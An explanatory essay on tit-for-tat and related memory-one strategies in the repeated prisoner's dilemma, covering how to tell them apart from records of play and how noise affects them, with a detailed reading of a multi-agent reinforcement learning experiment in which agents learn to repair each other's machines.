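# Tit-for-tat in learning agents and how to test for it

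## What is tit-for-tat, and what must an agent be able to do to play it?

Tit-for-tat is a strategy for two parties who meet repeatedly and can help each other or refuse at each meeting. A player using it helps at the first meeting and then does whatever the partner did last time. Biologists use it to model how unrelated animals could come to help one another, and game theorists use it to show how selfish players can sustain cooperation. Computer scientists have also reported it in artificial agents that learn by trial and error.

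Those reports raise a problem of evidence, because two agents that help each other at every meeting may both be playing tit-for-tat, or may both help regardless of what the other does. The record of their meetings looks the same either way. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to define exactly what the strategy is and what abilities it requires.

### The game and the rule

The usual setting is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). The table gives the agent's payoffs, and the partner's are symmetric.

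| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent cooperates | 2 | −2 |
| Agent defects | 4 | 0 |

In the usual notation, the payoffs are T = 4 for defecting on a cooperator (the temptation), R = 2 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 0 for mutual defection (the punishment), and S = −2 for cooperating with a defector. An agent that cooperates loses 2 and gives its partner 4, so it always gets 2 more by defecting, whatever its partner does. Two selfish players who meet only once therefore both defect and get 0, though each would have received 2 if both had cooperated.

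Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and copies its partner's previous move in every later round. If p_XY is the probability that an agent cooperates after a round in which it played X and its partner played Y, then TFT has p_CC = p_DC = 1 and p_CD = p_DD = 0, so the agent's own last move doesn't affect its next one. A table of five entries, four for the possible previous rounds and one for the start, describes the whole strategy. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) use such tables for the simplest agents they train in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Changing one or two entries turns TFT into generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift, and an observer can easily mistake any of these for TFT.

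The strategy came from Anatol Rapoport, who entered it in a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. Game theorists submitted programs, every program played every other for 200 rounds, and TFT, the simplest entry, earned the highest total score. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament, which TFT also won. It won without ever outscoring its partner in a match. With the payoffs above, when TFT plays a program that always defects (AllD), TFT gets −2 and AllD gets 4 in the first round, and both get 0 in every later round. AllD wins that match but earns only 4 points over 200 rounds, while two TFT players earn 400 each.

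In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton applied TFT to evolution, giving mathematical form to an idea from Trivers's *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971). Trivers had proposed that natural selection can favour helping non-relatives, even when this harms the helper at first, if the recipient later returns the help. *The psychology of reciprocal altruism* (Stevens and Duque, 2016) summarises his conditions. The help must benefit the recipient more than it harms the giver, and the chance of a return must be high, as it is when the same individuals meet often and regularly swap roles.

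An experiment that Krams, Krama, Igaune and Mänd published in 2008 illustrates tit-for-tat in pied flycatchers, small birds that mob owls to drive them from a nest. When an owl threatened the test pair, one neighbouring pair came to help and another did not. An hour later, owls appeared at both neighbours' nests at once. Of 32 test pairs, 30 attacked the owl near the neighbours who had helped, 2 stayed at home, and none went to the neighbours who had not helped. Birds that helped unconditionally would have had no reason to prefer one nest to the other.

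### When cooperation is the best reply

Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability δ. An agent that always cooperates with a TFT partner gets 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). An agent that always defects gets 4 in the first round and 0 in every later round, for a total of 4. Always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

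An agent might instead defect once and then go back to cooperating. When it defects, it gets 4 instead of 2, a gain of 2. If there is a next round, which has probability δ, TFT defects while the agent cooperates, so the agent gets −2 instead of 2, a loss of 4. After that both cooperate again. Defecting once is better than always cooperating only if 2 is more than 4δ, so the threshold is again δ = 1/2.

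The two checks agree because of the payoffs. Against TFT, each time the agent cooperates, it lowers its payoff by 2 now and raises it by 4 next round if there is one, regardless of what else it has done. The expected net gain is 4δ − 2, so every pattern of defection loses when δ is above 1/2 and breaks even when δ is exactly 1/2. With other payoffs, the two thresholds can differ. With the values common in the literature (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), permanent defection beats cooperation only until δ reaches 1/2, but a single defection does so until δ reaches 2/3, so checking only permanent defection gives the wrong answer between those values.

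But this derivation is an argument for cooperating in every round, as Zhao and colleagues also note, and not for tit-for-tat. The rule "always cooperate" (AllC) earns exactly as much against a TFT partner as TFT does, since neither ever defects first. An agent that has only met TFT therefore has no incentive to learn retaliation, and its steady cooperation is no evidence that it would retaliate.

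### Conditional and temporal

*Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (Bakker, Everett and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that can repair one another's machines. It takes tit-for-tat to mean that one agent repairs the other's machine "if and only if" the other does the same, and calls this a "complex, conditional and fundamentally temporal strategy". Being conditional and being temporal are separate requirements, and an agent can meet one without the other.

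Help is conditional when it would have been different had the partner acted differently. Tit-for-tat helps if and only if the partner helps, so it must both help a partner that helps and refuse one that refuses. AllC meets only the first requirement because it always helps, and AllD meets only the second because it never does. An experiment that shows an agent withdrawing help from a selfish partner therefore tests only the second requirement. Testing the first requires a partner that starts, or resumes, helping.

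Help is temporal when it responds to something the partner has already done. Two individuals can help each other without either responding to the other's help. Stevens and Duque describe "symmetry-based reciprocity", in which A and B help each other more than A and C do simply because A and B spend more time together. The favours A and B give and receive would balance, but because of proximity. The flycatchers meet the temporal criterion, since the test pair responded to the neighbours' conduct an hour later.

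### Telling, attributing, remembering

To respond to a partner's past act, an agent has to tell help from refusal, link the act to the partner who did it, and still have that information when its turn comes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each move is labeled cooperate or defect, so an agent can tell directly whether its partner helped or refused. In a simulated world where helping means walking to a broken machine and standing beside it, a partner who has not arrived may be refusing or may still be on the way. The agent has to infer which from what it sees.

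Tit-for-tat requires an agent to connect each act with the partner who did it, which takes no effort when there is only one partner. With several partners, this connection separates tit-for-tat from a simpler rule. *Rats show direct reciprocity when interacting with multiple partners* describes *direct reciprocity* as "help someone who has helped you" and *generalized reciprocity* as "help anyone if helped by someone". To follow the generalized rule, an agent must remember that it received help, but not who gave it. The two rules produce identical moves between two players, so a two-player test cannot show which one an agent follows. Direct reciprocity does not always require recognising individuals either. Stevens and Duque give the example of fish that return to the same spot to be serviced by the same cleaner fish, and need only remember the spot. An artificial agent whose partner always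 works at the same station could likewise respond to what happens at that station without distinguishing one partner from another.

TFT requires only one bit of memory per partner, but people are not good at keeping track of it. In a 2011 experiment by Stevens, Volstorf, Schooler and Rieskamp, people remembered a partner's last action less accurately the more partners they had and the more encounters with others came in between. Evolutionary simulations suggested that TFT would have difficulty evolving at these error rates. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* reports a different simulation in which TFT dominated the population while its players had perfect recall, but a rule based on indirect reciprocity (helping according to how someone treated third parties) replaced it once they sometimes forgot a partner's last act.

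### Policies with and without memory

A computer stores one bit without error, so an artificial agent can remember its opponent's last move if its design includes a place to store it. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to raise its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. It learns a *policy*, a function from what it observes and remembers to its next action. Researchers often train and test an agent in *self-play*, which means against copies of itself or against other agents that learned alongside it.

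The discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards, plays the same role as δ, and Zhao and colleagues use it to model the chance that the game continues. But when helping takes many steps, the discount usually applies to each step, not each exchange of favours. At the 0.99 per step that Bakker and colleagues used, a reward 69 steps away is worth about half as much as an immediate one. An agent that gives up 2 now to get 4 back later would therefore lose by helping if the return took more than about 69 steps.

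An agent cannot learn to play tit-for-tat, however long it trains, if its policy has no memory and its observation leaves out the past. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such an agent receives the same input every round, so it must cooperate with the same probability every round, whatever its partner does. A selfish partner's best reply is therefore to defect.

The simplest way to let an agent respond to its partner's last act is to include that act in its observation. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) does this by defining the learner's state as the pair of moves from the previous round. A policy without memory can then play TFT, because the observation already contains the partner's last move. The alternative is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next and can learn what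 to keep in it. *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the recurrent network as the general solution and the enlarged observation as sufficient when the agent needs only a certain length of history. Bakker and colleagues gave their agents a recurrent network, so those agents could in principle store who had helped them. A recurrent agent may still learn to ignore this information and help unconditionally.

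### Reciprocity in a policy and reciprocity through learning

An agent can also stop helping a partner that refuses without following a conditional rule. Suppose an agent learned to cooperate in every round by playing against TFT, and its partner is then replaced with AllD. The agent now gets −2 a round, where defecting would get it 0. If it keeps exploring and learning, its parameters will shift until it defects. Over thousands of rounds, the agent has responded to refusal by refusing, although its choice in one round never depended on the partner's move in the round before. It would not reliably respond to cooperation by cooperating, because with a partner that always cooperates, defecting gets it 4 a round and cooperating gets it 2, so it should also learn to defect.

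An experimenter can separate this from tit-for-tat by freezing the policy, which means keeping its parameters fixed during the test. Against AllD, the frozen unconditional helper loses 2 in every round, while a frozen TFT agent loses 2 once and defects from then on. With fixed parameters, the partner's conduct can affect the agent's behaviour only through what the agent observes and remembers. During training, it can also affect behaviour through rewards and parameter updates, and the experimenter cannot tell from the moves alone which route produced a change. It helps to freeze the partner too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies stay fixed and incorrect when all the agents are changing during training.

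A frozen policy can still adapt within an episode (one complete run of the game, after which the agent's memory normally resets). *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of repeated rock-paper-scissors, where an agent with memory can work out which move its opponent favours, counter it, and start afresh against the next opponent. Because this adjustment is part of the policy, a frozen test can detect it if the partner's refusal and the agent's chance to respond fall within the same episode.

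A frozen test cannot detect reciprocity that exists only because an agent keeps learning. If a frozen agent keeps helping a defector, its policy is not conditional in the situations tested, but the agent might well have stopped helping if training had continued. Reciprocity through learning can also produce a conditional policy. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), the training method that Zhao and colleagues set out to improve, each agent takes into account how its own policy will change its partner's next learning step. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with simple table policies trained this way learn to play TFT with high probability. When training ends, the agents no longer influence each other's learning, but the conditional rule stays in the table, where a frozen test can detect it.

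## Which rules resemble tit-for-tat, and when can they be told apart?

Tit-for-tat (TFT) is one of many memory-one rules, which depend only on the previous round. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) writes such a rule as an opening probability of cooperating, p_0, followed by the probabilities of cooperating after each outcome of the previous round, (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD). TFT has p_0 = 1 and (1, 0, 1, 0). If these four probabilities can only be 0 or 1, there are 16 possible combinations. Some of these rules cooperate with copies of themselves as steadily as TFT but react very differently to a defection.

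### The rules

*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) uses the same notation for the rules that game theorists discuss most. All six rules in the table except AllD cooperate in the first round.

| Rule | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Always cooperates |
| AllD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Always defects |
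| TFT | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copies the partner's last move |
| Generous TFT | 1 | g | 1 | g | Returns cooperation, and forgives a defection with probability g |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Cooperates until someone defects, then always defects |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Repeats its move after a high payoff, changes it after a low one |

The opening move matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* lists suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It has the same entries as ordinary TFT, (1, 0, 1, 0), but two suspicious TFT players defect against each other in every round, while two ordinary TFT players cooperate in every round.

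Grim trigger differs from TFT only in p_DC. TFT goes back to cooperating as soon as its partner does. Grim trigger defects after its partner's first defection and then keeps defecting, however long the partner cooperates, because its own last move was always a defection.

Win-stay-lose-shift (WSLS), or Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move earned T or R (4 or 2 here) and changes it if the move earned S or P (−2 or 0). It therefore cooperates after mutual defection, which is the only entry where it differs from grim. Against AllD, WSLS cooperates in every other round and averages −1, while AllD averages 2. Against AllC, a single accidental defection earns WSLS 4, so it keeps defecting.

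Generous TFT exists because mistakes do great damage to TFT, as shown below. But too much generosity makes defection profitable. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund set g at the largest value that avoids this:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

Each term rules out one way of exploiting the agent in a game with no foreseeable end. A partner that defects once gains T − R. In the next round, the agent defects with probability 1 − g, and if it does, the partner loses R − S. The partner therefore gains nothing on average from defecting once if T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), and solving for g gives the first term. A partner that always defects gets T with probability g and P otherwise, which averages no more than R if g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

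With T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, both limits are 1/2, so g is 1/2. With the common payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so g is 1/3. Baek and colleagues write g as 1 − c/b in a game where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. The first set of payoffs corresponds to c = 2 and b = 4, which also gives g = 1/2.

If the game might end after any round, the highest safe value of g is lower. Cooperating reduces the partner's payoff by 2 now and raises the chance that generous TFT cooperates next round by 1 − g. This adds 4δ(1 − g) to the partner's expected payoff, where δ is the probability of another round. The gain must be at least 2 to offset the loss, so at δ = 0.9, g can be at most about 0.44.

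Tit-for-two-tats defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Four entries cannot describe it, because after it cooperated and its partner defected, its next move depends on what the partner did the round before. A rule with two rounds of memory has 16 histories to respond to, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 such deterministic rules, compared with 16 that remember one round. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, which makes this comparison, describes tit-for-two-tats as more forgiving than TFT when players make mistakes, while still resisting exploitation. But a partner that alternates between defecting and cooperating can still exploit it. This partner never defects twice in a row, so it gets 4 and 2 in alternate rounds, an average of 3, while tit-for-two-tats averages 0.

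### Three contrasts

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, summarise the four probabilities by their average and three contrasts:

- reciprocity = ½[(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)]
- persistence = ½[(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)]
- matching = ½[(p_CC + p_DD) − (p_CD + p_DC)]

Reciprocity is how much more often the agent cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Persistence is how much more often the agent cooperates after it cooperated itself than after it defected. Matching is how much more often it cooperates after both players made the same move than after they made different ones. The table below adds a rule with entries (1, 1, 0, 0), which ignores its partner and repeats its own last move.

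| Rule | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching | p_CD − p_DC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AllD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TFT | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Generous TFT (g = ½) | ½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Grim trigger | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeat own last move | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Different rules can have the same reciprocity score. Generous TFT and grim both score ½, though generous TFT forgives half of all defections and grim forgives none. A rule can also score 0 while still responding to its partner. After cooperating, WSLS cooperates again only if its partner also cooperated, and after defecting, it cooperates only if its partner also defected. These two responses cancel in the average, so WSLS scores 0. AllC and AllD score 0 on every contrast, and only the average of their four entries distinguishes them.

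The last column of the table is a tempting shortcut. It compares the two histories in which the players made different moves, and TFT gets the most extreme possible score, −1. But subtracting reciprocity from persistence gives

½[(p_CC + p_CD − p_DC − p_DD) − (p_CC + p_DC − p_CD − p_DD)] = p_CD − p_DC

so the shortcut mixes the two. Take an agent with entries (0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1). Whatever it did itself, it cooperates 20 percentage points more often after its partner cooperated, so its reciprocity is 0.2. Its persistence is 0.6, and p_CD − p_DC is 0.4. Since TFT scores −1, someone who used this difference to measure reciprocity would conclude that the agent punishes cooperation and rewards defection. Han and colleagues measured four language models with positive reciprocity and even greater persistence, and the shortcut would have got the sign wrong for all four.

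### One record, many rules

The contrasts are easy to calculate when the rule is known. An observer who has only a record of play must first estimate the four probabilities, and can estimate only one of them from steady cooperation. The table shows what happens when two agents with the same rule play each other without mistakes.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
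| Entry that decides each move | p_0 | p_CC | p_CC | p_CC |
| Two AllC agents | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Two TFT agents | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Two grim agents | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |

The three rules agree on p_0 and p_CC. They differ on p_CD, p_DC and p_DD, but those entries apply only after a defection, and no agent has defected. Two WSLS agents would produce the same record, as would an AllC agent paired with a TFT agent.

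A longer record of unbroken cooperation does not help distinguish these rules, because they all give it a probability of 1. A thousand rounds let us estimate p_CC more precisely than ten, but they contain no information about the other three entries. Of the 16 deterministic memory-one rules, the 8 with p_CC = 1 all fit the record. If the missing entries can take any value between 0 and 1, the agent's reciprocity could be anything from −½ to 1.

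Unbroken defection is just as ambiguous. Two AllD agents produce it, and so do two suspicious TFT agents, each of which would cooperate once its partner did.

Players, like observers, can have trouble telling rules apart. According to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*, AllC can invade a population of TFT players because a TFT player cannot distinguish an AllC partner from another TFT player. A WSLS player can distinguish an AllC partner from another WSLS player once it defects by accident. The AllC partner keeps cooperating, and the WSLS player keeps exploiting it, whereas another WSLS player would defect in reply.

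Baek and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who could use only deterministic rules that respond to the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat (TFT) tended to replace always-defect (AllD). Once there were no defectors left to retaliate against, always-cooperate (AllC) replaced TFT. AllD then replaced AllC, because retaliation no longer kept defectors out.

Histories that rarely occur also have little influence on how a rule develops. *Emergence and suppression of cooperation by action visibility in transparent games* studies players who sometimes see their partner's move before choosing their own. One entry in a player's rule applies only when the player has just defected and now sees its partner cooperating. Generous TFT rarely defects, so this entry has almost no effect on its behaviour, and evolution may take a very long time to improve the entry. Training may likewise have little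 influence on how an agent responds to defection if its partners have almost always cooperated.

### Which histories separate the rules

To identify the rule, experimenters have to produce a defection, which they can do by scripting the partner's moves or forcing one of the agents to defect. Suppose a scripted partner plays C, D, D, C in the first four rounds. The agent's moves in the first five rounds would be as follows.

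| Agent's rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllC | C | C | C | C | C |
| TFT | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | C | C | D | C | C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | D | C |

Five rounds separate all five rules if the agent makes no mistakes. Both defections are necessary. If the partner defected only once and then kept cooperating, tit-for-two-tats would look exactly like AllC, and WSLS exactly like grim. The partner also has to return to cooperation, because TFT and grim make the same moves until round 5.

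It takes more than one game to identify generous TFT. With g = ½, it cooperates half the time in rounds 3 and 4 and always in round 5, so it produces the sequence for AllC, TFT, WSLS or tit-for-two-tats with probability ¼ each. The chance that it matches TFT in all of five separate games is (¼)^5, or about 1 in 1,000.

The test can only choose among the rules on the list. An agent that retaliates only after three consecutive defections would cooperate in all five rounds, just like AllC. So would an agent that starts by cooperating and then repeats its own last move. No partner could separate this repeater from AllC, because the two rules differ only after the agent itself defects, and neither ever does. The experimenter would have to change one of the agent's moves to a defection and then see whether it went back to cooperating.

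This also limits what an experimenter can measure, because the reciprocity contrast needs p_DC and p_DD, and an agent that never defects provides no data on either. With a scripted partner, the experimenter can still measure p_CC − p_CD, the drop in cooperation when a partner defects on an agent that has just cooperated. This difference is 1 for TFT, grim and WSLS, ½ for generous TFT with g = ½, and 0 for AllC. It shows whether an agent stops cooperating after a partner's defection, but not what would make it cooperate again.

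### What mistakes change

If agents sometimes make the wrong move, defections occur without an experimenter forcing them. Suppose two TFT agents, A and B, have been cooperating and A defects by mistake. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. The round after that, they swap roles, so A defects and B cooperates. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the result as a deadlock in which the players keep alternating, one defecting while the other cooperates. Each gets 4 and −2 in alternate rounds, an average of 1 per round instead of the 2 they earned when both cooperated.

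Only another mistake can end the alternation. If the agent whose turn it is to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the agent whose turn it is to cooperate defects, both defect until one of them errs again. When every move has the same small chance of error, the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes in the long run. Their average payoff is (2 − 2 + 4 + 0)/4 = 1, the same as if they chose every move by tossing a coin each.

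This long-run result doesn't depend on the size of the error rate. Let ε be the probability that an agent makes the opposite of its intended move, and let x be the probability that its partner cooperated in the previous round. A TFT agent cooperates with probability (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)x. In the long run this probability must equal x, so x = ½ for any ε between 0 and 1. This is why performance "deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low noise levels", as Molander (1985) found in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*.

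The error rate ε determines how quickly cooperation declines towards ½. Each round multiplies the excess over ½ by 1 − 2ε, so the excess halves about every 34 rounds when ε is 1 per cent and about every 350 rounds when it is 0.1 per cent. In a ten-round game with 1 per cent errors, two TFT agents still cooperate in about 95 per cent of their moves.

Some other rules recover from mistakes better, and some much worse. The next table gives the long-run results when two agents with the same rule play each other and each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong. It uses the error model of Baek and colleagues with the payoffs from this game.

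| Rule | Cooperative moves | Payoff per round | Rounds in which both defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllC | 99% | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| Generous TFT (g = ½) | 98% | 1.96 | 0.04% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 97% | 1.94 | 2% |
| TFT | 50% | 1.00 | 25% |
| Grim trigger | 1.5% | 0.03 | 98% |
| AllD | 1% | 0.02 | 98% |

With g = ½, generous TFT forgives half the defections it meets, so each mistake leads to only one further defection on average. Two WSLS agents recover by both defecting once. The agent that defected by mistake got 4 and defects again, the other got −2 and switches to defecting, and then both get 0 and switch back to cooperation. Grim agents never forgive, so they can resume cooperation only if both cooperate by mistake in the same round. If grim remembered every past defection instead of just the last round, even a joint mistake would not restore cooperation. Grim and WSLS therefore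 end up near opposite ends of the table, although they differ in only one entry.

Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament with noise in which tit-for-tat did rather poorly and strategies did well if they cooperated more than their partners. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*) found in experiments with people that noise reduced cooperation when the partner played strict tit-for-tat.

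Which forgiving rule does best depends on which other rules are available. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) reports that WSLS did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations. Baek and colleagues found that when players give up little payoff by cooperating and can respond only to their partner's last move, allowing random choices promotes cooperation because it makes generous TFT possible. When players can also respond to their own last move, WSLS works best, and allowing random choices brings no further gain.

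An agent's probability of forgiving a defection can change with experience. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, built an agent that estimates whether its partner meant to defect. If it considers only the latest round, it treats a defection as a mistake when its prior estimated probability that the partner intended to cooperate was above 1 − ε, or 95 per cent with 5 per cent errors. The agent might therefore forgive a partner it has learned to trust but punish a stranger for the same defection. Because its p_CD changes, a single set of four entries would misdescribe it.

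This agent did consistently better against TFT than a similar agent that took every defection at face value. But when it played a copy of itself, cooperation fell sharply, to 25 per cent, as the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent.

Mistakes let an observer see some of the histories that steady cooperation leaves out. If both players sometimes make errors, any outcome can follow any other, so a long enough record contains all four histories and can reveal all four entries. The length needed depends on the rule. In the long run, two TFT agents produce each history in a quarter of their rounds. When ε is 1 per cent, two AllC agents both defect only once in 10,000 rounds on average, so an observer would need a very long record to learn their p_DD.

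Mistakes also change the entries. If an agent makes the wrong move with probability ε, an intended cooperation probability p appears in the record as ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which multiplies every contrast by 1 − 2ε. With 1 per cent errors, TFT's reciprocity falls only from 1 to 0.98. With 25 per cent errors it falls to ½, and TFT then has the same three contrasts as error-free generous TFT with g = ½. The average of the four entries still distinguishes them. It is ½ for the error-prone TFT agent and ¾ for the generous one, because errors make TFT sometimes defect after cooperation as well as cooperate after defection.

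Short games often contain no mistakes. If two TFT agents play ten rounds and each move has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that all 20 moves go as intended is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. An observer of those games would see only cooperation, which two AllC agents would also produce.

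## What happened when a selfish agent was put into a trained group?

In 2021, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind and MIT trained agents that learned to repair each other's machines. When they replaced one agent with another that had never learned to help, its neighbour stopped helping too. The researchers took this as evidence of tit-for-tat. How strongly it supports that conclusion depends on who gained from each repair.

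### The Supply Chain game

The game takes place on a two-dimensional grid with four processing centres along a chain. Units of goods enter at a source, pass the centres in order from 1 to 4, and leave at a sink. Each unit stops at every centre until the centre's owner processes it by standing on the centre's tile, which earns the owner a reward of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. On each step, a new unit has a 10 per cent chance of entering, and the units already in the chain move forward one space. A unit that runs into another one disappears, so nobody earns anything more from it.

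Each time an agent processes a unit, its centre has a 25 per cent chance of breaking down, and a broken centre lets nothing through. Repairing it takes two agents at once, one on the centre and one on a repair tile beside it. An agent processes four units on average before its centre breaks, counting the one that breaks it, so an agent that nobody helps can expect a total reward of about 4 for the episode.

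To help, an agent has to leave its own centre, where it could be earning. Helping an agent upstream, towards the source, can make up for that loss even if the partner never helps in return. For example, agent 4 gains directly from repairing centre 3, because no units reach agent 4 while centre 3 is broken. Helping downstream benefits the helper only if the partner returns the help. Agent 3 gains nothing directly from repairing centre 4, which handles units only after agent 3 has finished with them.

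Bakker and colleagues trained a population of eight agents, each with its own neural network that included a recurrent layer for memory. For each episode, they drew four agents and assigned them to the centres at random, so "agent 4" means whichever agent is working at centre 4. An agent saw the grid as a 13-by-13-pixel image and could move in four directions or wait. Training lasted a billion steps.

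The agents earned reward only for processing units, and nothing in the training method favoured returning help. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) had instead designed a learning algorithm to make agents reciprocate.

### Measuring who helps whom

Bakker and colleagues tracked help by counting how often each agent repaired each other agent's centre in an episode and dividing by the total number of breakdowns. They call this table the *care matrix*, C. Here, C_ij is the care that agent i gives agent j. The paper also describes the entries the other way round, as care received, but this doesn't affect the score below.

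That score, *care reciprocity* or S, measures how symmetric the matrix is. If Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped, C has a symmetric part C_sym = ½(C + Cᵀ) and an antisymmetric part C_anti = ½(C − Cᵀ). S compares their sizes:

S = (‖C_sym‖ − ‖C_anti‖) / (‖C_sym‖ + ‖C_anti‖)

Suppose two agents, A and B, each have a centre that breaks down ten times. In the first example, each repairs the other's centre every time, whatever the other does, so each gives 10/20 = ½. In the second, A still repairs everything and B repairs nothing. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix.

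| | C | C_sym | C_anti | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both help unconditionally | (0, ½; ½, 0) | (0, ½; ½, 0) | (0, 0; 0, 0) | 1 |
| Only A helps | (0, ½; 0, 0) | (0, ¼; ¼, 0) | (0, ¼; −¼, 0) | 0 |

If A gives a and B gives b, then S = (a + b − |a − b|)/(a + b + |a − b|), which is the smaller amount divided by the larger. S doesn't depend on the total amount of help, so two agents that each repair 3 per cent of the other's breakdowns score 1, as do two that repair all of them.

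S therefore measures whether help is symmetric, not whether it is conditional. Two unconditional helpers get the highest possible score, and so do two tit-for-tat agents. A tit-for-tat agent whose partner never helps follows the same rule but scores 0, because it helps once and gets nothing back. With four agents, S can be 0 even when each gives as much help as it gets. This happens if each agent helps only the next one around a circle, so no two agents help each other.

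Bakker and colleagues could not tell from a high S whether their agents would stop helping a partner that refused to help. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* about language models that succeed in groups of identical copies.

### How mutual help emerged

In the run that Bakker and colleagues describe as typical, the agents went through four phases as they learned to help. The description of the end of phase 4 comes from a short conference version of their paper.

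| Phase | Ended after about | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 million steps | Agents learned to move around and process units, and tried out some repairs |
| 2 | 40 million steps | Agent 2, and to a lesser extent agents 3 and 4, repaired centre 1 |
| 3 | 120 million steps | Agent 1 began repairing centre 2 in return, and agent 4 began repairing centre 3 |
| 4 | 145 million steps | Agent 3 began repairing centre 4 in return |

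All the help in phase 2 went upstream, so it benefited the helpers directly. According to Bakker and colleagues, agent 2 then learned that repairing centre 1 raised its reward only when centre 2 was working. This gave agent 1 a reason to keep centre 2 running. S and agent 2's reward both rose suddenly. In phase 4, agent 3 likewise learned that agent 4 repaired centre 3 only when centre 4 was working. An appreciable number of units reached the sink only after that.

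On this account, the downstream agents' help was already conditional before the upstream agents began to return it. The downstream agents had also met partners that did not help, which gave them a chance to learn to withhold help. But what they learned is inferred from the order in which care and rewards changed, and that order cannot show what agent 4 would do if agent 3 stopped helping.

A second run went differently. Agent 4 was the first to help agent 1, and agents 2 and 3 followed. In phase 3, agent 2 started getting help from agent 3 instead of agent 1. Consistent mutual help emerged only in the last phase, when agent 3 learned to return agent 4's help. That phase ended after about 350 million steps.

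The paper describes these two runs as representative of all eight. Averaging the eight runs hides the distinct phases, because the jumps came at different times. S also varied widely between runs, even at the end of training, so some groups ended up with much more balanced help than others.

### Replacing agent 3

Bakker and colleagues put a selfish agent at centre 3 to test whether the help was conditional. This agent had been trained separately, in a setting where broken centres repaired themselves with probability 10 per cent on each step, and had never learned to help. The agents at centres 1, 2 and 4 came from the original training, where centres never repaired themselves and agents had learned to help. The four played together after training had converged, presumably with frozen policies.

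The selfish agent did not repair centre 4. Agent 4 did not repair centre 3 either, although it did when a caring agent worked there. Bakker and colleagues concluded that their agents had learned that helping benefits them only if the partner helps back "and thus if their own processing center is also being cared for".

The result is evidence against unconditional help, but it doesn't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because the two behave the same way towards an agent that never starts helping. Win-stay-lose-shift fits less well, since it would have repaired centre 3 after about half the breakdowns.

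The care matrix also adds up repairs over a whole episode, so it doesn't show their order. Toward a selfish agent, tit-for-tat would help once and then stop, while suspicious tit-for-tat would never help. Both would leave an entry close to zero, and the published matrices omit entries below 0.01.

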